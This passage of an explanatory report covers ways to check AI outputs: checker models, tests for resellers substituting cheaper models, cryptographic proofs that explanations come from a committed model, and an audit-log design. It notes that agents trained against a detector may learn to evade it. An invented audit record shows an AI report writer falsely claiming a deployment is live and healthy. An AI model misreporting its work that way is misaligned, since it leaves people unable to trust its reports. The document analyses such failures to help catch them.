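The choice of checker matters, since the model that judged claims in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study was far too lenient. Dai and colleagues found a possible reason. Their model readers overestimated the share of their evidence that came from something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A checker that makes this mistake could accept an agent's earlier statement as proof of its later one.

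Any company that keeps its logs can run such a checker on its own, although having a large model read a long log costs more than looking up a receipt. Yang and colleagues advise using FaithDetector to support human review, not replace it. They also warn that training agents against an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it.

### Testing which model answered

A log entry may name a model that never ran. A company that sells access to an expensive model could save money by running something else. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version and a model from another family.

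Customers can test for this without the seller's cooperation. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each. For every prompt, they compare pairs of answers and count the positions where the text matches. They then calculate a distance:

distance = (average match within the trusted copy's answers) + (average match within the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two)

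Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 places on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the copy and one from the service also match in 12 places on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time.

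With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77% of the time. It always detected a swap between models from different families, but it detected some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about 75% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from Meta's published versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Compression or a wrongly implemented setting can also change the answers, so a failed test doesn't prove fraud.

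The tester also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Anyone with enough computing power can run Llama, whose weights are public, but the only reference for a closed model is the official service.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three unofficial resellers of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with the official services. It relied mainly on fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to special questions with a library of answers from known models. Of the 24 models on offer, 11 failed. The model that two of the resellers sold as GPT-5, for example, looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

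The researchers then checked both methods on six services they had set up themselves, half of them honest:

| Method | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Equality test | 4.7% | 18.7% |

A service can also pass these tests and still be unreliable. One reseller's Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right fingerprint and passed the equality test on mathematics and science questions. But it scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service, and failed the equality test on two sets of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. A pass is therefore weak evidence about kinds of questions the test didn't include.

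A dishonest reseller could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests a method for estimating the share of requests a reseller diverts, using 16 models. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't show which model wrote a particular answer, so a customer still depends on the provider's labels for that, including those for fallback models. Gao and colleagues leave adapting their test to image generators for future work.

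### Proving that an explanation came from the model

Cryptography can tie an explanation to a particular decision. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that wants to keep its credit model secret while proving to applicants that it hasn't substituted a more innocuous model to produce the explanations.

The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. When someone applies, the bank explains its decision with a method called LIME, which generates slightly altered versions of the applicant's data (300 in the main experiments) and runs the model on each. LIME then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and the largest weights in that sum become the explanation. The bank and the applicant both contribute to the random number that determines the altered versions, so the bank can't choose convenient ones.

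Finally, the bank sends a zero-knowledge proof that it did the calculation correctly with the committed weights. The applicant's software can check the proof without seeing the weights. This would stop a bank from explaining its decisions with a different, fairer-looking model, as the imaginary company did in the fairwashing experiments.

A proof took up to 1.5 minutes to create on a server with 64 processors and 0.12 seconds to check. These times are for tiny models, such as a neural network with two layers of 16 units. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by an image classifier. Proving a whole explanation from a large chat or image model is therefore still far from practical. The bank also has to cooperate from the start, because it must commit to its model before any applications arrive.

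A valid proof doesn't guarantee that LIME's explanation is faithful. Suppose the bank's model refuses applicants if either their income or their rent is above average, but not if both are. This rule is artificial, but a complicated model can contain similar patterns. For an applicant who is average on both, the altered versions are spread about equally across the four combinations of higher or lower income and rent. Raising income then turns about as many approvals into refusals as refusals into approvals, so LIME gives income a weight near zero. The same happens with rent. The proof would be valid, but the explanation would suggest that neither income nor rent matters, even though the two together determine the model's decision.

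A tester could catch the mismatch in this example by measuring how often the weighted sum agrees with the model on similar applicants. But as Rudin argued, two models can agree while using different facts.

Yadav and colleagues also point out that a bank could train its model to discriminate while producing innocent-looking explanations. The proof would still be valid because the explanation came from that model. Preventing this would require a proof of how the bank trained the model. If a language model turns the explanation's weights into a letter, the proof does not cover the letter, although an applicant who also receives the weights can compare the two.

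### Letting each component explain its own part

In Gilpin's proposed layered design, the subsystems also use their explanations to defend their actions to each other. The main application is self-driving cars, and one aim is to anticipate failures instead of justifying them afterwards. People could also add layers to an explanation, for example to annotate it or state how certain it is.

Subsystems will sometimes contradict each other. A car's camera system might report a cyclist while its laser scanner reports an empty road. Another component has to reconcile these reports before the car can act or produce an explanation, but Gilpin's short paper doesn't describe that component in detail. In the mushroom app, a reconciler could detect that the chat model wrote a confident paragraph about a verdict with only 55% confidence, then block the paragraph or add a warning.

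But someone would also have to check the reconciler. If it is another language model, it becomes one more explaining model, and its neat account may hide the disagreement that an investigator most needs to see. Any model added to check the reconciler would need checking too.

It would be better to keep the subsystems' original statements beside the reconciled account, so that people can see what the reconciler dropped. Developers could also plant contradictions and count how many the reconciler reports, much as Dai and colleagues did with altered records. They could catch some conflicts without a model, for example with a fixed rule that flags any verdict shown to the user without its confidence figure.

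If the camera and the scanner rely on the same faulty map, they may agree and both be wrong, leaving no contradiction for a rule or a model to reconcile. The approach also requires components that can give meaningful reasons, so it doesn't work with an image model that returns only a picture.

### An audit record for a planner, a tool and a report writer

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" although the healthy result came from an older version of the software. The record below is invented but contains a similar mistake. A shop owner wants to replace version A of an online checkout with version B.

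| Entry | Led to by | Component | Received | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Shop owner | Nothing | "Put version B live and tell me when it works." |
| 2 | 1 | Planner, model P, release 3 | Entry 1 and a list of tools | "The change is small, so I will skip the trial run." Instruction to deploy version B |
| 3 | 2 | Deployment tool, release 5.1 | The instruction from entry 2 | "B is queued. A is running. Health: good." Signed receipt |
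| 4 | 3 | Report writer, model R, release 2 | Entries 1 and 3 | "Version B is live and healthy." |

The report's claim that version B is live is false. According to entry 3, version A was still running and the good health result was for version A. The record also shows that the report writer received the tool's full output, so it had the information it needed and the mistake was its own. If it had received only the words "Health: good", the fault would lie with the software that shortened the message.

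This assumes entry 3 is accurate. The signature shows that nobody changed the tool's output after the tool returned it. A second record from the server could confirm which version was running.

Suppose version B then fails, and the owner asks why the planner skipped the trial run. Entry 2 contains a reason, but the planner wrote it. The planner may have skipped the trial because the change was small, because the owner seemed to be in a hurry, or because the trial tool came last in the list, and the record would be the same in each case. Rerunning the planner with a larger change or a reordered list would show what usually influences its choice, but not necessarily what influenced it this time.
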